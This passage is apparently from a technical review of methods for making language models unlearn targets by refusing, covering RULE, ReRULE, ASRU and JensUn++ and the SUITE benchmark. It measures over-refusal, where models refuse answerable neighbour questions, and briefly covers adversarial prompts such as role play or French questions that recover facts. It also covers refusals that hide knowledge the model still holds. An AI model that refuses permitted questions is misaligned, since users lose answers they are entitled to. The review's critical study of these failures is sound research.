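| After warm start | 57.1 | 83.2 | 71.6 | 77.4 |
| After GRPO | 27.7 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 73.7 |

The warm start caused 10.2 of the 13.9 points of retention lost, and the second stage recovered none of them. The second stage barely changed the score on plain questions about neighbours but lowered it by another 7 points on fill-in-the-blank sentences. It also increased forgetting by a further 29 points while reducing retention by less than 4, a much better trade-off than the warm start's.

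The boundary queries may have corrected refusals about other celebrities but not about topics close to the target. Learning to answer questions about Rowling gives a model little training on questions about actors in films of King's novels. Alternatively, the model may have stopped refusing some neighbour questions while getting others wrong, and these changes could have cancelled out in the overlap scores. Counting refusals before and after the second stage would show which explanation is right.

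RULE shows little sign of over-refusal further from the target. On RWKU's tests of general ability, reasoning went from 41.0 to 41.7 and factual knowledge from 53.7 to 54.8. But the baselines also stayed close to the original on reasoning, so this is not a particular strength of RULE, and Zhang and colleagues report no such scores for the run with replaced boundary queries. RULE's truthfulness score rose from 36.4 to 50.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to honest abstention, meaning that the model became more willing to admit that it doesn't know something. This would be an improvement where the model doesn't know the answer, but it could also make the model refuse questions it could answer.

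Zhang and colleagues also cite a gap between the rewards on training questions and on new ones as evidence that the model generalizes instead of memorizing. Such a gap normally suggests the opposite, because a model that generalized perfectly would earn about the same reward on both. The low overlap on RWKU's own questions about the target is better evidence that the refusals extended to questions outside the training data.

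### What the Pareto claim means

The paper's title claims "forget-retain Pareto optimality". One method dominates another if it is at least as good on both forgetting and retention and better on at least one. A method is Pareto optimal within a comparison if no other method dominates it.

RULE forgets more than all nine baselines but retains less than any of them, so it neither dominates nor is dominated by any baseline. Six of the nine are Pareto optimal in the same comparison, and so is the original model, which has the highest retain quality of all. Strictly, RULE with GRPO is not Pareto optimal, because the PPO version is 0.3 points better at forgetting and 0.2 points better at retaining. These differences are surely too small to matter, which shows that Pareto optimality is a poor guide to the size of an advantage.

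Pareto optimality also doesn't rule out over-refusal. The run with replaced boundary queries had the lowest forget score, 19.9, so no other run dominates it, even though it lost almost three quarters of its overlap on neighbours. A model that refused every question would also be Pareto optimal, because its forget score would be near zero.

Choosing between methods therefore requires deciding how many points of forgetting a point of retention is worth. Compared with SimNPO without retain data, RULE with GRPO gains 12.4 points of forgetting and loses 2.8 points of retention, so it is better unless a point of retention is worth more than about 4.4 points of forgetting. RULE with Reinforce++ gains 17.5 points and loses 12.3, so it is better only if a point of retention is worth less than about 1.4 points of forgetting. Many operators would probably accept the first trade-off, but the second is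 much less attractive for a model that has to answer questions about people it was not meant to forget.

Zhang and colleagues also compare whole curves instead of single scores. They plot forgetting against retention for each method, leave out points below a minimum retain quality, and calculate the area under the rest of the curve. RULE has the largest area at every minimum from 40 to 70 percent. They say models below 40 percent have collapsed and are no longer useful.

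This is stronger evidence than the label, since it covers a range of trade-offs. But the comparison stops at a minimum of 70 percent, just below RULE's average of 73.7. Going by the averages, an operator who required 75 percent would have to choose one of the baselines. The areas for gradient ascent and SimNPO also drop to zero once the minimum reaches 60 percent, which is hard to reconcile with their average retain qualities of 79.8 and 76.5. Perhaps too few of their points remained to form a curve, in which case the zeros would not mean that these methods had failed.

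### Refusing without forgetting

All of these scores depend on what the model writes, and a model trained to refuse may still have the knowledge. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in models that read images, which can stop mentioning a concept but still represent it internally and recognize it when asked in another way.

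Results on adversarial prompts suggest that RULE leaves much of the knowledge in place. Overlap on these prompts fell from 74.7 to 38.3 after training, but it was still more than twice the score on plain questions. If training had erased the facts, role play or a question in French should not recover so many of them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested relearning. They used RULE to make a model unlearn a target, fine-tuned it again on the original passages about that target, and checked whether its answers returned. They report that the model strongly resisted relearning and that the forgetting persisted. On the project's code page, they add that further experiments show robustness to attacks with and without access to the model's internals.

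Resistance to relearning is useful to an operator who worries about later fine-tuning, but it isn't good evidence of erasure. Fine-tuning on passages about King trains the model to continue text about him. The passages include no questions, so they do little to stop the model from refusing questions. It could learn every fact in them and still reply that it isn't familiar with King. A model that has just been retrained on the facts and still doesn't give them is more likely to be withholding them than to lack them. A better test would fine-tune the model on correct answers to a few questions about King, then ask about facts that those answers didn't contain. If the model answered correctly, it must have kept those facts.

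## Two successors of RULE: replaying hard questions, and models that read images

RULE's second stage made the model forget more, but it recovered none of the retention lost during the warm start. One possible reason is that a model trained with GRPO learns least from the questions it keeps getting wrong. ReRULE, by Pang and colleagues, tries to fix this by reusing the model's attempts at those questions. Three of its six authors also worked on RULE. A second successor, ASRU, adapts RULE to models that read images as well as text. Its experiments include a cleaner test of what happens without boundary examples.

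### Easy questions and hard ones

Pang and colleagues tracked the reward on individual questions during RULE training on MUSE-Books. The reward soon rose and stayed high on some questions, but stayed low for most of the run on others. These hard questions included ones about Hagrid's dragon and Snape's years at Hogwarts.

The model learns almost nothing more from questions it already handles well, so late in training most of the remaining signal comes from the hard ones. But GRPO uses each group of rollouts for one update and then discards it. If the model finally names the dragon in one rollout out of eight, GRPO reinforces that answer only once.

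The paper says that hard questions often lie near the boundary between what the model should refuse and what it should answer. However, it counts any question as hard if the average reward is below a threshold, and the reward can be low for other reasons. For example, a model that never learned the dragon's name can earn at most half the reward, even if it correctly tries to answer instead of refusing.

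### How replay works

Each training step of ReRULE's second stage has up to four parts:

1. The model writes eight answers to each of 32 questions, which include forget queries and boundary queries.
2. GRPO scores the answers and updates the model, as in RULE.
3. The program stores every group whose mean reward is below a threshold τ in a replay buffer, along with its answers.
4. Once the buffer is large enough and training has passed a set step, the program draws 32 stored groups and makes a second update from them.

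On MUSE-Books, τ is 0.4, and replay starts after step 26 if the buffer holds at least 500 groups. On RWKU and TOFU, τ is 0.6, and replay can start after steps 15 and 6, respectively.

An earlier version of the model wrote the stored answers, so they no longer reflect what the current model would write. ReRULE corrects for this with an importance weight on each answer:

$$\tilde\rho(y\mid x) = \operatorname{Normalize}\left(\operatorname{Clip}\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

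Here π<sub>old</sub> is the version of the model that wrote answer *y* to question *x*, and π<sub>θ</sub> is the current version. If an answer's probability was 1 percent when the model wrote it and is 3 percent now, the ratio is 3. Clipping limits how far the ratio can move from 1, so that a few old answers can't dominate the update, but it also makes the correction inexact.

The update multiplies this weight by the answer's advantage, so an answer with an advantage of zero has no effect, no matter how often the program replays it. The table shows how this works for some possible groups under RULE's rewards.

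| Group of eight answers | Mean reward | Stored at τ = 0.4 | Stored at τ = 0.6 | What replay teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowling: eight refusals | 0 | yes | yes | nothing |
| Rowling: seven refusals, one correct answer | 0.125 | yes | yes | to give that answer more often |
| Rowling: eight wrong answers | 0.5 | no | yes | nothing |
| King: eight answers that name him | 0.5 | no | yes | nothing |

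Replay can therefore help a model that sometimes answers questions about Rowling, because it trains the model on each rare answer several times instead of once. It can't help a model that always refuses them, because it doesn't sample new answers. Groups of eight refusals also waste space in the buffer. Storing groups whose rewards differ, instead of groups whose rewards are low, would avoid this.

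The algorithm decides whether to store a group of answers for replay by comparing the group's mean reward with the threshold τ. At a threshold of 0.4, it would store a group with three correct answers and five refusals, which has a mean of 0.375. Pang and colleagues say this threshold stores only cases with a reward of 0, because a single answer can earn only 0, 0.5 or 1. If that were true of whole groups, every stored group would have identical rewards and replay would do nothing.

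The paper also extends RULE's theorem to claim a lower limit on the risk for ReRULE. The new formula counts every replayed token as additional evidence, discounted for uneven importance weights. A group replayed a hundred times would count almost a hundred times, even though its eight answers never change. A group made up entirely of refusals also counts. The formula therefore gives little reason to expect fewer wrongful refusals.

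### Small gains on RWKU

| Method | Forget quality | Naturalness | Neighbours, fill-in-the-blank | Neighbours, questions | Retain quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 89.1 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 73.7 |
| ReRULE with GRPO | 24.2 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 68.8 | 74.1 |

ReRULE improved on RULE by 3.5 points in forgetting and 0.4 points in retention. Its score on plain questions about neighbours fell by 2.5 points, so there is no clear sign that the model refused fewer of them.

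Most of the fall in naturalness comes from the helpfulness rating, which dropped from 71.9 to 56.3. Refusals that name the target score higher on this rating, so ReRULE's refusals may have become more generic. Its answers may also have become worse in other ways.

Some of ReRULE's better forgetting may come from longer training rather than from replay. ReRULE made up to 37 updates per target, while the RULE scores here come from Zhang and colleagues, who made 20.

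The gains are also smaller than the differences between research groups' results for the same method. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists RULE with GRPO at 32.5 for forgetting and 71.9 for retention, using the same model and benchmark. These scores are 4.8 and 1.8 points worse, respectively, than the original figures. With PPO, the retention gap is 12.5 points.

### The disputed gain on MUSE-Books

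The main result for ReRULE is a rise in retain quality on MUSE-Books from 46.3 to 56.2. But the original RULE paper reported 55.6.

| Method | Overlap continuing the novels | Overlap on questions about them | Helpfulness | Retain quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | not given | 55.2 |
| RULE, original paper | 0.0 | 0.9 | 81.4 | 55.6 |
| RULE, as listed with ReRULE | 0.0 | 1.4 | 38.2 | 46.3 |
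| ReRULE, τ = 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| ReRULE, τ = 0.6 | 6.6 | 1.3 | not given | 52.3 |
| ReRULE, τ = 1.0 | 4.3 | 1.4 | not given | 53.7 |
| ReRULE, random storage | 0.0 | 1.5 | not given | 46.3 |

The two papers' measures appear to match. Both use Llama 2 7B and the same shares of the data, and both measure word overlap on the benchmark's retained questions. They also report identical scores for the original model and all nine baselines. ReRULE's gain is 0.6 points instead of 9.9 when measured against RULE's published score.

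Pang and colleagues don't explain the lower figure, but they report that RULE's retain quality was unstable during training, so the score may depend heavily on when training stops. The two papers share authors, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation. The rerun model also behaved differently in other ways, with a helpfulness score less than half the original.

The random-storage control is meant to show that replay works only when it concentrates on hard cases. With random storage, retain quality was 46.3, the same as for RULE. But the paper classes 67.5 percent of the MUSE-Books cases as hard early in training, so about two-thirds of the randomly stored cases should have been hard at first. It is strange that replaying them produced none of the gain.

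The result for τ = 1.0 makes this harder to explain. At that setting the program stores every group except those in which all eight answers earn the full reward, and replaying the excluded groups would have no effect anyway. Training with this buffer should therefore give much the same result as training with a random one, yet retain quality was 7.4 points higher. Pang and colleagues give one score per setting and don't measure how much scores vary between runs. Since two reports of plain RULE differ by 9.3 points, chance could account for much of the pattern.

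ReRULE showed no benefit on TOFU. Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 7B unlearn two of TOFU's invented authors, and both methods scored 0.165 on the statistical test of forgetting and 0.132 on overlap with the true answers. The model's general usefulness was slightly lower with ReRULE (0.608 compared with 0.615). They attribute the lack of benefit to TOFU's smaller share of hard cases, although they still class 47.5 percent as hard at a threshold of 0.4.

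This version of TOFU is also a weak test of over-refusal. Ordinary supervised refusal training scored 0.632 for usefulness, higher than either reinforcement learning method. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that supervised refusals spread far more when a model is trained to forget ten authors rather than two.

Replay adds little training time, because the program doesn't have to generate the stored answers again. Training time rose from 21.2 to 22.3 hours on RWKU, from 6.8 to 7.1 on MUSE-Books and from 1.8 to 2.0 on TOFU, or by about 4 to 11 percent (the paper gives 5 to 11 percent). Even a modest gain would justify the extra time, but repeated runs of both methods would have to confirm the gain first.

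### Steering a model toward refusal

Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASRU*, changed the warm start as well as the boundary examples. Their models answer questions about pictures, such as which city the person in a photograph lives in. They used MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark with profiles of 500 invented people and 153 real celebrities. They trained each model on the invented profiles, then made it unlearn 5, 10 or 15 percent of them.

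ASRU's warm start changes the model's activations (the numbers each layer computes while processing a question) rather than training the model on written refusals. The change is meant to make a question about a target produce activations like those for a question about a person absent from its training data.

To find the right change, Guang and colleagues showed the model computer-generated faces it didn't know, together with questions about private details. They averaged its activations at layer 17 over these questions, did the same for the forget set, and subtracted:

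$$v = \bar a_{\text{unknown}} - \bar a_{\text{forget}}$$

They then adjusted a single weight matrix in that layer. For a question about a target, the activation *a* should become *a* + λ*v*, where λ sets the size of the shift. For a retained question, the activation should stay the same. Unlike RULE's warm start, this one uses retained examples from the beginning.

The paper states that the steered model still refuses some questions it should answer, which is why a second stage is necessary. This is plausible because activations for the forget and retain sets overlapped heavily in the original model, so a matrix that shifts one set will probably shift some of the other.

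But the reported scores show hardly any over-refusal. Steering alone lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's overlap on retained people from 0.570 to 0.556 and didn't change its score on celebrities. The model also seldom refused questions about the targets. In tests of the 4-billion-parameter version, only 5 to 8 percent of rollouts were refusals at the chosen settings.

That may be an advantage, because at this rate a third to a half of groups of eight would already contain a refusal for GRPO to reinforce. RULE's warm start lowered retention on RWKU by about 10 points, while steering lowered retention by less than 2 points here. Because the models and benchmarks differ, only a direct comparison could show that steering is better, and the paper doesn't include one.

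### Boundary examples from the retain set

ASRU's second stage takes its boundary examples from the benchmark's retain set instead of having a language model write them. This avoids invented facts, and the examples match the forget queries in form because both come from the same kind of profile. The paper describes the examples as highly similar to the forget set but doesn't explain how the team measured similarity or selected for it.

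This approach requires access to a retain set, which operators usually lack in real unlearning. ASRU used 27.3 percent of the retain set when unlearning 5 percent of the profiles. If the retain set contains the other 95 percent, that is about five boundary examples for each example in the forget set.

The reward checks the conditions below from top to bottom and uses the first that applies. It recognizes refusals with RULE's list of patterns.

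| Answer to a forget query | Reward | Answer to a boundary example | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the true answer | 0 | Matches the true answer | 1 |
| Refuses | 1 | Refuses | 0 |
| Overlap above 0 and below 0.4 | 0.5 | Overlap above 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | Anything else | 0.1 |

This removes the half point that RULE gives for naming the target, so a plain true answer to a forget query now scores 0. A wrong answer to a boundary example usually gets 0.1, where RULE would give 0.5. But some false answers about a target still score well. If the truth is "The individual has a pet rabbit", the reply "A dolphin" gets 0.5 because both contain the word "a".

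In the main formula, each rollout consists of one answer to a forget query and one to a boundary example, and its reward is the sum of the two answers' rewards. This pairing keeps forget queries from outnumbering boundary examples. Under RULE's reward, such an imbalance could make refusing everything earn more than answering everything. With the pairing, both of those policies earn 1, and refusing only the target earns 2.

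Adding the rewards also obscures which response was good. Suppose a model correctly refuses a question about a target and wrongly refuses its partner. If the other rollouts in the group have lower total rewards, GRPO reinforces both refusals. Over many groups the wrong refusals should become less common, but only if the model sometimes gives a proper answer instead. An appendix describes the main version as separate training and mentions a joint reward only for a variant that puts both questions into one prompt, so it is unclear how much the main experiments used these sums.

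| Part of the recipe | RULE | ReRULE | ASRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Written refusals that name the target | Same as RULE | Steering of one layer |
| Boundary examples | GPT-4o-mini swaps the name | Same as RULE | Sample from the retain set |
| Reward | Separate for each question | Same as RULE | Sum over a pair, in the main formula |
| Answers used for updates | New ones | New and stored ones | New ones |

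### What ASRU's headline gains measure

Guang and colleagues compared ASRU with NPO, gradient ascent, two versions of gradient ascent that use retain data, and MMUnlearner, which changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set. None of these methods trains a model to refuse. The comparison leaves out RULE and supervised refusal training, so it can't show whether ASRU improves on either.

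The abstract reports 24.6 percent better unlearning, which is the average of 21.96 percent for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and 27.26 percent for the 8-billion one. Each model's figure matches the average relative reduction in multiple-choice accuracy and word overlap on the forget set, compared with the best baseline on each measure. The same calculation on the benchmark's separate test set gives about 15 percent. The 24.6 percent figure also excludes the third model, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

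The other headline result is a 5.8-fold improvement in "generation quality". GPT-4o-mini rated answers about the targets from 0 to 5, once for how well they refused in context and once for how little they leaked. The larger Qwen model averaged 3.0, compared with 0.7 for the best baseline, a ratio of about 4.3. The ratio for the smaller model was about 7.4, and the two ratios average to 5.8.

ASRU's refusal rating was 3.7 times the best baseline's with GPT-5.1 as the judge, and 3.0 times with Claude 4.5. These ratios are large partly because the baselines score close to zero. The rating mainly measures whether a model refuses, since a correct answer gets 0 and a wrong guess gets 1 or 2, so ASRU is expected to beat methods that don't aim for refusals.

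On the larger Qwen model, ASRU retained more than every baseline. Overlap on retained people fell from 0.570 to 0.540, compared with 0.494 for the best baseline, and overlap on celebrities fell from 0.430 to 0.398, compared with 0.372. ASRU also forgot more than every baseline, a combination RULE did not achieve on RWKU. The advantage was tiny on the smaller Qwen model. On LLaVA, four of the five baselines had higher multiple-choice accuracy on retained people than ASRU.

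The retained people are a fairly easy test because the boundary examples come from the same set. The celebrities are a better test because they appear in neither the forget set nor the boundary set.

### Training without boundary examples

The published test of RULE without boundary queries replaced them with another target's questions, which made the result hard to interpret. Guang and colleagues instead left out the boundary examples and trained only on the forget set. The table shows word overlap for the larger Qwen model.

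| Version of ASRU | Targets | Retained people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.600 | 0.570 | 0.430 |
| Full method | 0.398 | 0.540 | 0.398 |
| Steering only | 0.577 | 0.556 | 0.430 |
| GRPO without steering | 0.553 | 0.546 | 0.409 |
| No boundary examples | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.275 |
| Half the boundary examples replaced by noise | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| All boundary examples replaced by noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

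Without boundary examples, the model did almost equally badly on the targets and on the people it was supposed to retain. Its answers about the targets averaged 4.18 on the two refusal and leakage ratings, so most of them were probably proper refusals. It probably refused questions about the retained people too, although the paper doesn't count those refusals. This is better evidence than RULE's ablation provides that reinforcement learning on forget queries alone leads to over-refusal, and that boundary examples largely prevent it.

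The noise experiment tests whether any kind of added example is enough. The paper describes the noise only as samples unrelated to the task. When only noise was added, overlap was 0.30 on retained people, not much better than with no added examples, and even lower on celebrities. Guang and colleagues conclude that boundary examples should be similar to the forget set.

The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that the examples have to be relevant. It doesn't compare retained people who closely resemble the targets with retained people chosen at random. All the invented profiles have the same format, so a random selection might have worked just as well.

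Xu and colleagues come closer to testing similarity itself. They measured how near each retained example was to the forget set in the model's internal representations, and found that nearer examples lost more word overlap after unlearning. They then sampled the nearest examples more often during training. On RWKU with GRPO, this raised retain quality from 65.3 to 71.1 and made forgetting only 0.5 points worse. With PPO, retain quality rose from 61.6 to 67.7.

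These gains support choosing boundary examples that are close to the target. In the GRPO runs, however, other parts of the new method had first lowered retention, and the closer examples only raised it back to about RULE's level, which the same team measured at 71.9.

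## Where refusal should stop: tests with graded and overlapping questions

RULE's boundary queries are very close to the forget queries, but only in form. GPT-4o-mini writes them by changing the name and keeping the rest of the question, so a model could learn to refuse whenever King's name appears without learning which facts are about him. The table compares this refusal rule with a slightly broader one on four questions.

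| Question | Wanted response | Rule: refuse at King's name | Rule: refuse at his name or one of his titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the title of Stephen King's first published novel? | refuse | refuses | refuses |
| What is the title of J.K. Rowling's first published novel? | answer | answers | answers |
| Who directed the film *The Shining*? | answer | answers | refuses |
| What was the first novel by the author who created Pennywise the clown? | refuse | answers | answers |

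Name swapping trains the model on questions like the ones about King's and Rowling's first novels. A model following either rule would handle those correctly and earn the full reward, but it would answer the Pennywise question with *Carrie*. The broader rule is also plausible, because forget queries such as "Who wrote *The Shining*?" don't mention King and would teach the model to react to his titles.

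The swaps encourage these shortcuts because King's name appears in training only in questions the model should refuse. Training on a question such as "Who directed the film of Stephen King's *Misery*?" with its correct answer would break the link between his name and refusal, but swapping out the name can't produce such a question.

### Questions at graded distances

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a test that covers all four kinds of question. Its four forget topics are the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic the team listed 25 facts and wrote several types of question.

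| Type | Example from the Challenger topic | Wanted response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | How many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart | refuse |
| Reverse | Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff | refuse |
| Indirect | How many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred | refuse |
| Tier 0 | The year of the Challenger's first flight | answer |
| Tiers 1 to 15 | The shuttle Columbia, then other accidents and space missions | answer |
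| Same form | How many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres | answer |
| Shared words | The depth of the Challenger Deep, in the Pacific Ocean | answer |
| General knowledge | The year of Julius Caesar's assassination | answer |

Indirect questions and tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test. Each forget question comes in many versions, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no version elicits it. This criterion is much stricter than averaging word overlap. A language model judges the answers.

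The team first trained Llama 3.2 3B on a narrower set containing only direct questions and retained questions from tiers 1 to 5, copying the design of the benchmark in *Unlearning That Lasts*. They compared their own method, JensUn++, with JensUn, the "No idea" method from that paper; PDU, which treats unlearning as constrained optimization; and RMU, which pushes the model's activations on forget data in a random direction. The table shows the percentage of facts each model still revealed and the percentage of retained questions it answered correctly.

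| Method | Facts revealed, direct | Facts revealed, all types | Tier 0 | Same form | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 100 | 44 | 36 | 70 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0 | 16 | 0 | 6 | 42 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 16 | 26 | 58 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 12 | 20 | 64 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 0 | 34 | 56 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 64 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 36 | 70 |

RMU behaved much like the name-matching model. It revealed 4 percent of the facts on direct questions, but 80 percent once the test added indirect ones. When Peleg and colleagues asked ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", such as which company makes the car of that name, RMU produced gibberish every time. With a lowercase "challenger" it gave plausible answers. This shows that unlearning can teach a model to react to a word, but not that RULE has the same problem, because RMU doesn't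 train refusals.

NPO and PDU failed mainly on reverse questions, where each revealed 92 percent of the facts. Training on direct questions had made facts about the disaster less likely as answers, but it had not done the same for the disaster itself, which is the answer to a reverse question.

Tier 0 questions matter most for over-refusal. Four of the six methods, including JensUn++, answered none of them correctly, even though they had trained on retained questions about closely related topics, such as other space missions. The word "Challenger" had appeared only in the forget set, just as King's name appears only in RULE's forget queries. Training a model to answer questions about Rowling may therefore do little to keep it answering questions about the films of King's novels.

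NPO learned the answers to its training questions but lost other knowledge about the same subjects. It scored 76.5 percent on the training questions, compared with 27.7 percent for the original model. On new questions from the same tiers, it scored 20.8 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for the original. The narrow benchmark could not detect this loss because it tests retention on questions used in training.

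Training on SUITE's full training set cut the share of facts revealed from 96 to 12 percent for NPO and from 92 to 36 percent for PDU, though RMU still revealed all of them. JensUn++ revealed none, and its tier 0 score rose from 0 to 36. NPO's average retain score fell from 40.8 to 39.8, although Peleg and colleagues say that both forgetting and retention improved for every method except RMU.

It is less clear which of the added questions helped. Leaving out the same-form questions lowered JensUn++'s average retain score from 50.5 to 48.5. Leaving out the shared-word questions lowered it to 49.5 but raised the score on those questions from 62 to 68. The team suggests that the shared-word questions were redundant because tier 0 questions already contain words like "Challenger". If so, training mainly needs some questions that include the name and have a proper answer. The ablation doesn't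 include a run without tier 0, which would test this.

### Over-forgetting after four topics

In a harder experiment, the team made each model unlearn the four topics one after another. These are the averages for Llama 3.2 3B, in percent:

| Method | Facts revealed | Gibberish on forget queries | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 0.4 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 |
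| Gradient ascent, retain training | 38 | 84.1 | 17.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 |
| NPO | 29 | 25.3 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| PDU | 33 | 79.6 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 56.4 |
| JensUn | 14 | 77.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 53.0 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 38.7 | 40.1 | 54.6 |

Every method lost the most at tier 0. Beyond tier 0, distance made little difference. NPO lost about 12 points on both nearer and more distant tiers, but gradient ascent lost more on the distant ones, probably because its training included questions from tiers 1 to 10.

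JensUn++ revealed the fewest facts and kept the most at tier 0, although PDU did slightly better on the other tiers. On a second model, Ministral 3 3B, JensUn++ also revealed 3 percent of the facts, but its tier 0 score fell from 38.7 to 29.3. Adversarial prompts, including role play and questions in French or Spanish, raised the share of revealed facts by at most 2 points for any method.

These results favor JensUn++ somewhat, since the same team designed the test, the training data and the method. The team also chose each method's settings by its scores on the Challenger topic, so the results for that topic are probably a little optimistic. The retain scores count correct answers and don't separate refusals from mistakes.

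### How JensUn++ works

JensUn++ uses supervised training rather than a reward. To find a natural refusal, Peleg and colleagues asked the original model questions it couldn't answer, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a particular day. They put "Unfortunately" in front of its usual reply, which gave "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

The retain loss compares the trained model with the original at every word of the answer *y* to a retained question *x*:

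$$L_r = \operatorname{mean}_{(x,y)} \sum_t w_t\, \mathrm{JS}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and, unlike KL divergence, has a fixed maximum. *p*<sub>θ</sub> gives the trained model's probabilities for the next word and *p*<sub>θ₀</sub> the original model's. The weights *w*<sub>t</sub> put half of the total on the first word and split the rest equally among the others. This corrects the ordinary retain loss, which gives little weight to the first word even though it may determine whether the model answers or refuses.

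The forget loss uses the same divergence to pull the model toward the refusal. In half of the cases, the refusal directly follows the question. In the rest, the program first inserts the first *i* words of the true answer, with a probability proportional to 1/*i*. If the answer is "Launch Complex 39" and each word is one token, the program inserts one word in 27 percent of all cases, two in 14 percent and all three in 9 percent. With two words, the text is "Launch Complex Unfortunately, I am unable…", and the loss trains the model to say "Unfortunately" at the start, after "Launch", and after "Launch Complex". The model therefore learns to refuse even after it has started to answer. When trained without the inserted words, it still revealed 48 percent of the Challenger facts.

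The two losses pull with very different strengths over the course of training. At the start, the model still matches the original on retained questions, so the retain loss is tiny and the forget loss dominates. Once the model has learned to refuse, the reverse is true. JensUn++ corrects for this by rescaling the forget loss:

$$L = \lambda_f\,\alpha\,L_f + \lambda_r L_r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert + \epsilon}$$

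Here *g*<sub>f</sub> and *g*<sub>r</sub> are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the model's outputs, and ε is a tiny constant. If the forget gradient has size 2 and the retain gradient has size 0.1, α is 0.05, which shrinks the forget gradient to 0.1. The fixed weights used for Llama, 0.33 and 1, then make the pull toward refusal a third as strong as the pull toward the original model. The program rescales only while both losses are above a small threshold.

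Finally, the team pairs every retained question with a forget query in the same format. Each same-form question comes from a forget query, much as RULE's boundary queries do, and is paired with that query. The table shows the effect of pairing on the Challenger topic, in percent.

| Method | Facts revealed, unpaired | Facts revealed, paired | Retain score, unpaired | Retain score, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
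| Gradient ascent, retain training | 40 | 4 | 46.2 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 28 | 12 | 42.9 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 72 | 36 | 48.0 | 46.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 46.9 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 48.0 | 50.5 |

Pairing improved forgetting for every method that had room to improve, but it raised retention for only two of the five. The evidence that it makes forgetting more thorough is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces over-refusal.

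### Same form or related content

SUITE's results suggest that questions close in content to the forget queries are most at risk. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, reached a different conclusion by separating form from content. In their example, the targets are Rowling and King. Mark Twain is a neighbour by profession and Emma Watson by her connection to Rowling, while "When was Nelson Mandela born?" shares only the form of a forget query.

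To measure form, they replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and counted the single-character edits needed to turn one question into the other:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer question}}$$

The questions about King's and Rowling's first novels become identical after this replacement, so their similarity is 1. Chang and Lee counted questions as similar in form if they scored 0.75 or higher, and made sure the other neighbour questions scored 0.4 or less.

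The experiment used four methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn ten famous people. The methods were tuned to cause similar amounts of forgetting and used no retain data. The score combines word overlap, similarity of meaning, the probability of the true answer and entailment. The table shows the percentage of its original score that each group of neighbours lost.

| Method | Connected people | Same profession | Same form |
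|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| Supervised refusal | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| DPO with refusals | 76 | 70 | 82 |

Questions of the same form lost the most under every method, but under supervised refusal the difference was only 3 to 5 points. All three groups lost more than 70 percent, including the related questions. Questions that shared both form and content with the forget set did worst. RULE's boundary queries are often of this kind, since Rowling is also a novelist. They therefore train the model on some of the questions most at risk.

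Two other results are less reliable. The paper reports the same pattern for TOFU, but the scores in its appendix show greater losses for authors in the same domain under three methods and almost equal losses under NPO. The columns may be swapped. The paper also compares same-form questions about people with ones about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. Under supervised refusal, losses were 77 percent on the questions about people and 86 to 91 percent on the others, which would mean refusals can spread without a similar subject. But the gradient ascent and NPO rows are identical in all four nonhuman categories, which suggests a copying error.

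Chang and Lee then added each group of neighbours to training as retain data. Averaging their scores over the four methods with ordinary retain training gives the percentage of the original score that each group kept:

| Retain data used in training | Kept on connected people | Kept on same profession | Kept on same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected people | 50 | 50 | 39 |
| Same profession | 43 | 45 | 38 |
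| Same form | 46 | 50 | 53 |

Same-form questions were the best choice overall, which supports name swapping. But for tests about people connected to the target, training on questions about such people worked slightly better. A boundary set could include both kinds. Supervised refusal did poorly with every choice, keeping only about a third of its original score on same-form questions even when trained on them. The ordinary retain loss seems to have been the weak point, as it was in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues.

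The findings of Chang and Lee and those of Peleg and colleagues are broadly compatible. Emma Watson is less closely related to Rowling than the Challenger's first flight is to the Challenger disaster, and many tier 0 questions contain the target's name. A question's form may matter most among questions that don't mention the target, while sharing the target's name matters more among those that do.

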